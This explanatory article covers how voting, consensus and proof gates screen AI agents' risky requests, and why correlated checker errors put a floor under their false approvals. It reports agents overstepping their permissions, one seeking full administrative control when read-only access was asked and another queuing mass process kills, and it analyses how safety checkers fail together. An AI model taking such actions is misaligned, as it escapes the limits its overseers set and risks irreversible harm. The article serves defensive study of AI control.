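# Voting, consensus and proof requirements for fleets of AI agents: which designs reduce the risk of rare catastrophes

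## Gates, checkers and rare catastrophes: the terms and a worked case

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. One agent specification can run as many instances at once, each with its own context (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government). A fleet is many such agents working at the same time for one operator, often copies of one model or of a few. Nearly everything a fleet does is routine, but a few of its requests are not, such as requests to delete a production database or send a company's source code to an outside address.

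Operators can try to stop those requests with a gate, a procedure that every consequential request must pass before the system executes it. Most gates contain one or more checkers, which are agents or programs that approve or refuse another agent's requests. A request is dangerous if executing it would cause a catastrophe, and harmless otherwise.

Reid and colleagues compare this to separation of duties, the long-standing business rule that no employee may both initiate and approve a consequential action. The comparison fails in a way that matters a good deal for gates, because employees think differently from one another, whereas a flaw in an agent's specification appears in every instance of that agent.

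### A gate in everyday use

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses the simplest kind of gate, a single automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to undo. Shell commands, web requests and work outside the project go to a classifier, a language model whose only job is to allow or block them. It receives the user's messages and the bare command, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removes so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the check. When the classifier blocks a request, the agent receives a reason and usually finds another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a human.

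Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three requests that this gate stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent sought a role with full administrative control. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, with 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for company-wide, irreversible damage such as a leak of all its source code. The operator has to decide where on such a scale a catastrophe begins before anyone can count dangerous requests.

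The obvious alternative is to have a person approve each request, but in one test people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated check did. Anthropic had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had clicked through 50 or more prompts, the refusal rate was about 5%. These are a company's figures for its own product, and the testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the gap is wide, and a fleet produces far more requests than people can read.

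### Votes, agreement and proofs

A single checker is a single opinion. Designers who want more than that have three families of gate to choose from.

The most familiar design is a vote, in which several checkers examine the same request and the gate opens if enough of them approve. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies such panels for tasks like fact checking and code review. Li and Hai write the rule as k-of-n, where the gate opens if at least k of the n checkers approve. With five checkers, k = 5 requires unanimity, k = 3 a majority, and k = 1 a single approval.

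In the second family, the agents exchange messages, over several rounds if needed, until they settle on one answer, and the gate acts on that answer. Some agents may be faulty or hostile, a problem computer scientists worked on decades before language models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) restates their central result. If every agent can message every other, a procedure can guarantee agreement among N agents, B of which misbehave, if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Tolerating one bad agent therefore takes at least four agents, and tolerating two takes at least seven. This result covers agents that follow fixed rules, but language models' answers vary from run to run. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) examines how far the classical guarantees apply to language models. Agents can also agree on a wrong answer.

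The third family uses formal proofs instead of opinions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to attach a proof that its request respects agreed limits, such as a spending cap, and a small program checks the proof before anything runs. This approach builds on the proof-carrying code that Necula described in 1997. The proof covers only the limits that somebody has written down.

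### Two kinds of error

A gate can err by letting a dangerous request through (a false approval) or by blocking a harmless one (a false refusal). Anthropic measures both, calling them false negatives and false positives respectively, and finds that reducing one tends to increase the other. The first stage of its two-stage classifier is a quick pass with instructions to err towards blocking. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real dangerous actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. With both stages in place, false refusals fell to 0.4% and false approvals rose to 17%. Because the sample has only 52 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for that 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

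Li and Hai take this trade-off from the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who showed that a human organisation that requires unanimity accepts fewer bad proposals but also rejects more good ones.

A single false refusal usually does little harm because the agent tries another way, but frequent ones can reduce safety, because people who tire of the interruptions switch the gate off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

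### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to the tail

Suppose that one request in ten thousand is dangerous. A gate that approves everything is then right 99.99% of the time. If another gate is adjusted to refuse 1% of harmless requests instead of 2%, with no other change, its accuracy rises by almost one percentage point, but it approves as many dangerous requests as before. Accuracy is an average over all requests, and the dangerous ones are too few to affect it much. Tail risk is the chance of outcomes so rare and so bad that average accuracy is no guide to them. Judging a gate's effect on tail risk requires counting its false approvals, which are the dangerous requests it lets through.

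Even that count can mislead if the improvement comes entirely from the easier cases. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three language models decide how 1,189 questions on a betting exchange had turned out. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence got 83.43% of them right, against 82.42% for the best single model. In a second design, the models read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer. Of the 1,170 questions that went through both designs, 164 (14%) came out wrong in both. Voting can correct one model's error only when the other two are right.

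The same mechanism applies to dangerous requests, although they differ from betting questions and 14% is not rare. If the potential catastrophes are among the cases that the checkers get wrong together, a panel can gain a percentage point of accuracy without reducing tail risk.

### Independence and shared failure

Two checkers err independently if the fact that one has erred on a request gives no hint about whether the other has. The chance that both err is then the product of the separate chances:

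P(A and B both err) = P(A errs) × P(B errs)

Two independent checkers that are each wrong on one case in ten are both wrong on only one case in a hundred. Much of the appeal of a second opinion comes from this reduction in error. Kota's three models were each about 82% accurate. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been roughly 91% accurate, but it was 82.93% accurate.

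The multiplication fails when errors have a common cause. One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*, which he did. All three models reasoned soundly from the same ten sources, but those sources listed confirmed hosts and left out Powell, so all three answered no. More models given the same sources would very probably have answered no as well.

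The same thing can happen in a gate. Suppose an agent asks to delete a disk that an out-of-date inventory lists as unused. Every checker consults that inventory, so they vote unanimously to approve the request, and the deletion destroys the only copy of the customer records.

This is a shared failure, in which one cause makes many checkers err on the same case. Engineers call it common-mode failure. The cause can be a wrong document, or a blind spot that checkers share because they run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model, encounter a new fraud whose wording that model consistently misclassifies. All five miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This differs from conformity,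 where agents talk one another into a mistake. No agent in the example influenced another, so keeping the checkers apart would not have helped.

Using models from different makers does not necessarily prevent this. Another of Kota's questions was whether a budget bill that became law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, and the sources pointed to cuts of roughly $825 billion. The three models, from three companies, all identified the figures correctly but wrongly answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that a bill had become law.

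Measurements on current models suggest that such cases are not isolated accidents. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that errors correlate more strongly among more accurate models. Judging answers differs from judging dangerous requests, so the 7.7 figure should not be applied to a gate. Operators still have to demonstrate independence rather than assume it.

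### The running case

An invented case will help to compare designs. Its numbers are for illustration only.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Requests the fleet makes in a year | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous requests among them | 100 |
| Share of dangerous requests that each checker approves | 5% |
| Share of harmless requests that each checker refuses | 2% |
| Share of dangerous requests on which all checkers err together (part of the 5%) | 1% |

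One checker therefore lets through 5 dangerous requests a year, on average. One gets through because of a shared failure, like the stale inventory, that would have misled any other checker too. The other four get through because of the checker's own mistakes, which the case treats as independent between checkers. The case also counts each request once, although in practice an agent often tries again after a refusal.

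The two error rates are plausible. The 5% miss rate assumed here is close to the 5.7% that Anthropic's full gate missed in 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, though that gate did much worse on the 52 real actions. The 2% rate of false refusals lies between the 8.5% for the gate's quick first pass and the 0.4% for both passes together. The 100 dangerous requests and the 1% of shared failures are not based on measurements. The 1% deserves closer scrutiny because extra checkers of the same kind cannot remove that part of the risk.

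## Why adding checkers stops reducing risk

A single checker in the running case lets through five dangerous requests a year. If every checker must approve a request, three checkers let through about one a year, and nine also let through about one, because the running case assumes that 1% of dangerous requests mislead every checker at once. If the checkers' errors were independent, two would let through one dangerous request every four years, and three would let through one every eighty years.

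### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the original mathematical case for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, and each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if the votes are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

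The proof adds up the ways in which more than half of the voters can be wrong:

P(majority errs) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(n − j), summed over every j above n/2

Here j is the number of voters who err, and C(n, j) counts the ways to choose them. The rest of the formula multiplies n separate probabilities, which assumes that the voters err independently. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) points out that the majority's error rate can never exceed exp(−2n(p − ½)²), so it falls exponentially as voters are added. If each checker is right 95% of the time, a majority of three errs on 0.73% of cases, a majority of five on 0.12% and a majority of nine on 0.003%.

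If the checkers' errors are not independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer, and the theorem no longer follows. If the checkers always vote alike, the majority is wrong exactly as often as a single checker, no matter how many vote.

### The effective number of checkers

In most panels, the checkers' votes are correlated but not identical. A common way to describe such a panel is by the number of independent checkers that would be equally useful.

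Let Xᵢ be 1 if checker i errs on a case and 0 if it does not. Each Xᵢ has the same variance, σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The share of checkers that err is the average of the Xᵢ. Its variance combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(share) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A panel of m independent checkers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checkers:

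m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of checkers n grows, the equivalent number of independent checkers m approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between checkers. With ρ = 0.2, three checkers count as 2.1 independent ones, nine count as 3.5, and no panel counts as more than five.

This formula shows the diminishing returns from adding checkers, but not how often a gate will fail. Variance measures how widely the share of erring checkers spreads around its average. A gate fails when that share reaches a threshold, which is 100% if approval must be unanimous. Two panels with the same error rate and correlation can differ greatly in how often all their checkers err at once.

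In the running case, the correlation between two checkers' errors on dangerous requests is 0.19, so the effective number of checkers never exceeds 5.2. Putting 5.2 into the formula for independent checkers gives a predicted rate of one unanimous false approval in about 60,000 years, but the actual rate is one a year.

### Two models of shared error

Calculating a tail probability requires a model of how checkers come to make errors together. Two simple models give fairly similar probabilities for small panels but different ones for large panels.

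Li and Hai use a model that is standard in credit risk. Each checker forms a hidden score for the request:

Zᵢ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

W is the same for every checker, and εᵢ belongs to checker i alone. W and every εᵢ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A checker errs if its score falls below −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. This cutoff makes each checker right with probability p. W can be read as how easy the request is to judge, because a very low W lowers every checker's score.

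Once W has a particular value w, the checkers err independently, each with probability

θ(w) = Φ( (−Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × w) / √(1 − ρ) )

In an endlessly large panel, the share of checkers that err is exactly θ(w). The majority is therefore wrong whenever θ(w) exceeds one half, which happens when w is below −Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The probability of such a w is the error that remains however many checkers vote:

Error of an infinite majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

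For p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and √ρ is 0.775, so their ratio is 2.12 and the error floor is about 1.7%. A majority vote of infinitely many checkers would still make about a third as many errors as one checker. A ρ of 0.6 is realistic because it is close to the average that Li and Hai measured between models from different families.

The ρ in this model is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between errors. At a 5% error rate, a score correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.27. The formula for the effective number of checkers uses the error correlation, not ρ.

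The common-shock model is cruder. With probability s, a dangerous request comes with something that misleads every checker, such as the stale inventory in the previous section. Otherwise each checker errs independently with probability r. Under a k-of-n rule,

P(false approval) = s + (1 − s) × P(at least k of n checkers err independently)

The second term cannot be negative, so the false approval rate never falls below s, whatever the values of k and n. In the running example, s is 1% and r is 4/99 (about 4.04%), so each checker's total false approval rate is 5%.

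### Unanimous approval in the running case

Under majority voting, adding checkers can't lower the failure rate below 1.7% in the Gaussian example or 1% in the common-shock example. The two models give different results when every checker must approve. The table shows the expected number of dangerous requests, out of 100 a year, that get through under that rule.

| Checkers | Independent errors | Gaussian model, ρ = 0.6 | Common shock (the running case) |
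|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.77 | 1.007 |
| 9 | below 0.000000001 | 0.12 | 1.000 |

Three independent checkers would produce 100 × 0.05³ = 0.0125 false approvals. In the running case, three checkers produce 100 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³) = 1.007, which is 80 times as many. The second checker removes 96% of the false approvals that extra checkers can remove. The third removes most of the remainder, leaving almost none for the next six to remove.

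In the Gaussian model, false approvals keep falling towards zero as the panel grows. Each checker's chance of approving a request, θ(w), is always below 1, however misleading the request is, so a larger panel is more likely to include a checker that refuses it. The same reasoning applies to harmless requests, and Li and Hai prove that a panel that must approve unanimously ends up refusing everything as it grows without limit.

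In the common-shock model, a checker has no chance of refusing a request that carries the shock, so adding checkers doesn't help with those requests. Each added checker can still refuse harmless requests by mistake, so beyond the first few, more checkers mean more refusals and almost no extra safety.

The table also confirms that correlation alone is a poor predictor of how often all the checkers miss the same dangerous request. The Gaussian example has more strongly correlated errors than the running case (0.27 against 0.19), yet when all nine checkers must approve a request, about an eighth as many dangerous requests get through there.

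The right model for a real gate depends on whether some dangerous requests will almost certainly mislead every checker. A request backed by a false record that all the checkers trust comes close to this. The Gaussian model better fits requests that are merely hard to judge, and most gates probably face both kinds. Results from small panels will rarely show which model fits, because the two predict similar failure rates for two or three checkers and differ clearly only where failures are too rare to count easily. An operator who extrapolates from a small panel to a large one should therefore assume that the risk has a floor unless there is evidence against it.

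### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers had the same argument in the 1980s about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

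Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

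The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

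The result angered supporters of the method. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students objected that the programmers were students working without a disciplined process, that an acceptance test of 200 cases was too small, and that their own experiments had produced few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had found no evidence that the UCLA study tested independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test it, because programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

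That answer is convincing on independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have settled. They said that the result might not extend to other programs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives a reason to think the missile task was close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with a logical "or", so a wrong value for one condition has no effect on the output if another condition is true. Faults in different programs therefore stay hidden on most inputs and tend to cause failures on the same few inputs.

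Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. According to figures in the reply, a single program failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, while a majority vote of three programs failed on average on 4 in 100,000, making failure roughly 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failure more than 600 times rarer, or about one in a million inputs.

For the NASA programs, the reply's figures imply that a majority of three failed 30 times less often than a single program, while Bishop cites an unbiased estimate of only four times. Results also varied widely between trios. Bishop reports that 60–80% of the possible trios, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, but about one in ten cut the failure rate by 20% or less. An operator runs one particular panel, which may reduce failures much less than the average panel does.

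### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The programmers in these experiments did not copy one another, so something else must have made their programs fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that uneven difficulty is enough. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

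P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would equal the squared average. The variance is the excess over that rate, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard. Using separate teams, putting them in separate offices and forbidding them to communicate does not remove the excess as long as they all find the same inputs difficult.

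Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, re-examined the 27 programs to locate the faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors looked unrelated but made the programs fail on the same unusual inputs.

For a gate, x is a dangerous request and θ(x) is the chance that a checker drawn from the available pool approves it. If n checkers must all approve, the false approval rate is the average of θⁿ over dangerous requests. As n grows, requests with θ below 1 eventually contribute almost nothing to that average, so the remaining risk comes from requests that every checker would approve. Under majority voting, it comes from requests with θ above one half, and a large panel does worse on those than a single checker.

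The two models above make different assumptions about how θ varies. The Gaussian model spreads it smoothly over values below 1, whereas the running case sets it to 1 for one dangerous request in a hundred and to about 0.04 for the others. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this variation, and the table supports their doubt.

Their result assumes that all the programs come from one pool of programmers, who find the same inputs hard. Bishop describes a later refinement by Littlewood and Miller, in which different development methods make different inputs hard. Programs built by different methods could then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Adding a different kind of checker to a gate may therefore reduce risk even when adding more of the same kind no longer does.

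### Voting among language models

Fortuna and Bertalanič recently found a similar limit when language models vote. They asked 13 small open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and collected up to 30 separate answers per question from each model. The most common answer was barely more accurate than a single answer. Adding votes makes the result more likely to be the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, extra votes make the error more certain.

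The study also recorded how often at least one of the 30 answers was right, which matters because a unanimous gate makes a false approval only if every checker is wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a single answer was wrong 16.9% of the time on average, and all 30 answers were wrong on 11.6% of the questions, so 29 extra attempts removed less than a third of the failures. If errors had been independent, the chance of 30 wrong answers would have been practically zero. The models had to answer before explaining themselves, which lowers accuracy. All 30 answers also came from the same model, and a mixed panel would probably do better.

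Better ways of combining answers can correct some majority-vote errors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model compare the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged. On school arithmetic problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, this method found the correct answer 65% of the time. It helps much less when every agent makes the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to examine.

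Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, studied questions whose answers no program can check. They asked each of five open models every yes-or-no or true-or-false question 25 times, and also pooled all 125 answers to each question. They combined the answers in five ways, including a plain majority vote and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence. None of the five methods consistently improved accuracy, despite using 25 times the compute of a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, every method did about as well as guessing.

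The experiment found no consistent gain from voting, which doesn't rule out a gain in some cases. A majority vote raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% on a set of 100 factual questions, and lowered another's from 11.7% to 8.7% on a set of 35 expert questions. Both sets had too few questions to detect a small benefit reliably. The experiment also measured average accuracy on truth questions rather than missed dangers, so it can't be used to locate the floor of a particular gate.

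In the same study, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared facts cannot explain that agreement. Giving each checker its own sources would therefore protect against a stale inventory, but not against this kind of dependence.

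## Measuring shared failures and choosing checkers that differ

In the running case, an assumed 1% of dangerous requests mislead every checker at once. The operator of a real gate has to measure this co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every checker in a group is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes it as β and argues that it matters more than the average correlation between pairs of models, the figure most people report.

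When every checker approves a dangerous request, every k-of-n rule approves it too, so no choice of k can bring the false approval rate below β, the share of dangerous requests that every checker approves. If approval must be unanimous, the false approval rate equals β. β also limits how much a panel can improve on its best member, because no vote can correct a case that every member gets wrong.

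### Collecting cases and counting joint errors

The measurement starts with requests that people have labelled as dangerous or harmless. Dangerous ones can come from past incidents, near misses and security testing. The gate's own refusals are a poor source if used alone, because that log contains only requests that at least one checker refused. The measured co-failure rate would therefore be close to zero however bad the panel was.

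Each checker then examines every request with the instructions and evidence it would have in production, without seeing the other votes. The votes go in a table with a row for each request and a column for each checker. Operators should keep the whole table so they can later count the joint errors of any group of checkers without running the checkers again. If the joint error rate stops falling as the groups grow, the panel is probably close to the lowest rate it can reach.

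Dangerous and harmless requests need separate counts because a pooled rate mostly reflects whichever kind is more common in the test set.

Someone should also read the cases that every checker fails, because some of those failures will come from faults in the test. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 failed on five of them. One concerned a government resolution that the models had never received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine. In the other two, the models overlooked an option such as "both" or "none". A missing document counts as a real shared failure if the gate's checkers would lack it too, but failing an ambiguous question is weak evidence about the checkers.

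The program that grades the answers can also be wrong. Chen's first version misread long answers and mis-scored one model by 26 percentage points. For a later test on programming problems, Chen kept only the 63 of 140 problems for which the grading program accepted a known correct solution.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Joint errors are usually few, so the measured rate can be far from the true one. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, suits small counts because it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation. If the true co-failure rate is β, the chance of exactly j joint errors in n independent cases is

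P(X = j) = C(n, j) × β^j × (1 − β)^(n − j)

Suppose that the test produced K joint errors. The 95% interval runs from L to U, where

P(X ≥ K) = 2.5% if β = L

P(X ≤ K) = 2.5% if β = U

A true rate below L would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing K or more joint errors, and a true rate above U would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing K or fewer. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests.

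If three checkers all approve the same 3 of 300 dangerous requests, the estimated joint error rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. With 100 dangerous requests a year and a unanimous rule, that is between one false approval in five years and almost three a year. If there are no joint errors, the lower bound L is zero and the upper bound U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 300 cases, U is 1.2%, which is still compatible with one catastrophe a year at the same request rate.

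The upper end of the range for β shows how dangerous the gate might be. Chen uses the lower end, which sets an upper limit on how much any vote could gain over the best single model. One set of marked answers can therefore show that a panel isn't worth its cost before anyone builds it.

The interval assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the requests the gate will face. Ten rewordings of one incident don't count as ten independent cases, and no interval accounts for test requests being easier than real ones. Trying every possible trio and picking the one with the fewest joint errors also biases the estimate, because that trio's low count is partly luck. The operator should therefore measure its joint error rate on fresh cases.

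### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Suppose each of three checkers errs on 10% of dangerous requests and every pair errs together on 1%. Since 10% of 10% is 1%, each pair looks independent, with an error correlation of zero. Three very different panels fit these error rates, and the table shows how each would handle 1,000 dangerous requests.

| Requests on which | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
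|---|---|---|---|
| No checker errs | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| Exactly one errs | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| Exactly two err | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| All three err | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A given pair errs together whenever all three checkers err, and also in a third of the cases where exactly two err. That gives 0 + 10 requests in panel A, 1 + 9 in panel B and 10 + 0 in panel C, or 10 in 1,000 in each panel. The individual error rates are also the same across panels. In panel A, for example, each checker errs alone on 80 requests and with one other checker on 20, for a total of 100.

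The checkers in panel B err independently, since each errs 10% of the time and all three err together 0.1% of the time, which is 0.1³. In panel C, no two checkers err without the third. Under a unanimous rule, panel A lets through none of the 1,000 dangerous requests, panel B one and panel C ten. Under majority voting the order reverses, and panel A lets through 30, panel B 28 and panel C 10. All three panels have the same pairwise correlations, so a designer who knew only those could not tell which panel was safest under either rule.

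Chen gives a similar example with error rates of one half and points out that the mathematics is old. For three or more checkers, pairwise statistics alone cannot determine how often all of them fail together.

### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

The example shows what is possible, but Chen also measured how far real models depart from what their pairwise correlations suggest. The study used 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models, though some tests used fewer.

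| Test | Models | Cases on which all were wrong | Co-failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard (the hardest level) | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Programming contest problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), with answer options | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, without answer options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

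On MATH-500, Chen compared the observed rate of 5.2% with the predictions of the Gaussian model, in which each checker's hidden score combines a shared part with a private one. The model predicted 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

The second prediction is approximate because the measured correlations did not form a mathematically valid set. Adjusting them lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74, which makes the gap look somewhat larger. Chen also tried a Clayton copula, which makes joint failures more likely than the Gaussian model does, but it still predicted only 2.6%.

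The correct input to the Gaussian model is the correlation between hidden scores, which was 0.78. An easy mistake is to use the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers, which was only 0.53. The model then predicts a rate of 0.16%, about a thirtieth of the observed rate, which makes the gap look enormous. An earlier version of Chen's analysis contained this error.

The Gaussian estimate falls further below the observed rate as groups get larger. Chen drew 60 random groups of each size and divided the observed rate by the predicted one. The ratio is 1 for two models, because the fit uses pairs, and it rose steadily to 2.5 for all 67. Gates rarely have more than a handful of checkers, so this evidence suggests that a Gaussian estimate for a real panel would be too low by a factor of less than 2.5.

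Chen's explanation is that no model can answer certain questions, as in the common-shock model behind the running case. The data fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a test of this size can't distinguish a question that no model could ever answer from one that each model almost always gets wrong. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, and a few such errors among the 17 all-wrong cases would change the result noticeably.

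The result was similar on the programming problems, where the observed rate was 3.1 times the Gaussian prediction. The 90% interval is wide, from 1.5 to 6.2, because there were only five all-wrong problems. On MATH-Hard the ratio was 8.3, but Chen attributes most of the difference from MATH-500 to a lower fitted correlation, which shrinks the prediction. Using the MATH-500 correlation instead reduces the ratio to 3.3.

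The science questions are the most useful comparison for a gate. Chen took multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered and removed the options. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% among the 11 models that took both versions, and the co-failure rate rose from about zero to 12.7%. Five language models marked the free answers by majority vote, and the co-failure rate depends on how many of them must accept an answer for it to count as right. It is 24.1% if all five must accept it and 3.8% if one is enough.

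Guessing probably explains much of the difference. A model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so at least one of dozens of models is likely to be right by chance. A checker has only two options, approve or refuse, so a panel of uncertain checkers might also include one that correctly refuses by chance. But a checker that relies on a false record isn't guessing and will approve with confidence. Chen tested models on answering questions, not approving actions, and each test had few cases in which every model was wrong. None of these rates should serve as an estimate of β for a gate.

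### A case where the Gaussian model fits

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found that the Gaussian model describes joint errors well. They turned each of 4,183 multiple-choice medical questions into two yes-or-no questions, one asking whether the correct option was the answer and the other asking the same about a wrong option. Twelve models answered all 8,366. The researchers fitted a hidden-score correlation to each pair of models, averaging 0.55, and used the Gaussian model to simulate errors. The number of models wrong at once in the simulation closely matched the real number, including how rarely nine or more failed on the same question.

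This conflicts with Chen's result less than it seems to. The comparison used 12 models, far fewer than Chen's 67, and Chen's gap grows with the size of the group. Yes-or-no questions are also the easiest to answer correctly by chance. Finally, the comparison covers the whole distribution of errors. Cases where every model is wrong are a small part of that distribution, so a twofold gap in them would be hard to notice.

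Approving or refusing a request is more like answering a medical yes-or-no question than solving an open mathematics problem, which favours the Gaussian model for gates. But the medical results combine two kinds of error, accepting a wrong option and rejecting a right one, and only the first resembles a false approval. An operator who has seen too few joint errors to estimate their rate directly can use a Gaussian estimate for a small panel, but should treat it as optimistic.

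### Repeated samples and role prompts

Operators who find a high co-failure rate have several ways to make their checkers differ. Asking one model several times is the cheapest but produces the least difference. On hard exam questions, Chen found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model, against 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Li and Hai found a similar contrast in hidden-score correlations, which were nearly 1 for repeated samples and about 0.6 across model families.

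If two checkers have the same error rate p and an error correlation ρ, then

P(both err) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5%, two checkers would both miss 4.1% of dangerous requests if their correlation is 0.80, and 2.2% if it is 0.42. Of the five dangerous requests a year that get past one checker, a second check by the same model would stop about one, and a check by a different model would stop almost three. These numbers only illustrate the size of the effect, because correlations on exam questions may not match those on dangerous requests.

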